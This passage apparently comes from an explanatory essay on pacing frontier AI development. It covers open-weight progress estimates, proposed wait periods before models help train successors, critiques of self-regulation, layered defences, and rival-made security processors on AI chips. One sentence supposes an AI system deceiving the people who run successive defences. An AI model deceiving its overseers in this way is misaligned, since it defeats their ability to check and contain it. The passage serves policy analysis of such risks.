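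Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, roughly estimates how much progress would escape such a limit. Among models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed level of perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier (margin of error 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading labs, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the same would hold, since labs under a limit would have more reason to work on whatever it did not cover. Gan's labs responded similarly to a rule on safety spending.

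Anthropic has also proposed a speed limit. It promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days of every company, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. He would therefore accept a wait four to six times as long if it also bound Anthropic's rivals. Race models predict such a gap, but Anthropic may have had other reasons for the shorter wait, such as wanting to test it first.

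In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting AI companies regulate themselves at all. Responding to Amodei's September plan for a slower pace, which Altman and Elon Musk had both received favourably, Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was then winning the race. A common speed limit would suit whichever company was ahead, since everyone would slow down and keep their places. This gives companies that are behind a reason to refuse the limit, even if it is a good idea.

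An agreement among the leading American labs would not cover developers that did not sign, including those in China, or governments building AI in secret. It might also not cover people who modify a model after its developer publishes the weights. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that when many actors can build powerful AI, how each one builds it matters enormously. On that view, a good agreement among a few developers is useful roughly in proportion to their share of the total risk.

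### Making the least careful developer matter less

Some protection works whether or not the least careful developer cooperates. If vaccines, secure software and other defences could stop four out of five dangerous systems after release, each developer's risk would fall to a fifth, and the total in the example would drop from 8.7% to 1.8%. A sixth developer with a 5% risk, not bound by any law or agreement, would then add one percentage point to the total instead of 4.6.

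Like layered computer defences, this fails if one weakness defeats every layer. An AI system that can deceive the people running one defence might deceive those running the others. Defences against particular kinds of attack, such as rapid vaccine production, may also be useless against an unexpected attack. The figure of four out of five could therefore be far too optimistic for the most capable systems, which matter most.

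Redundancy can also allow rivals to rely on equipment that neither fully trusts. Aarne and Petrie suggest passing everything on an AI chip through two security processors, one made by each of two rival blocs, and locking the chip if their outputs disagree. A bloc could not then cheat by using a hidden flaw in one processor alone, because the other would have to produce the same false output. In their illustrative figures, the extra processor raises the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. The part that compares the two outputs remains a single point of failure, so both blocs need to trust the casing that protects it. If they cannot agree on one casing, each could build its own and put one inside the other.
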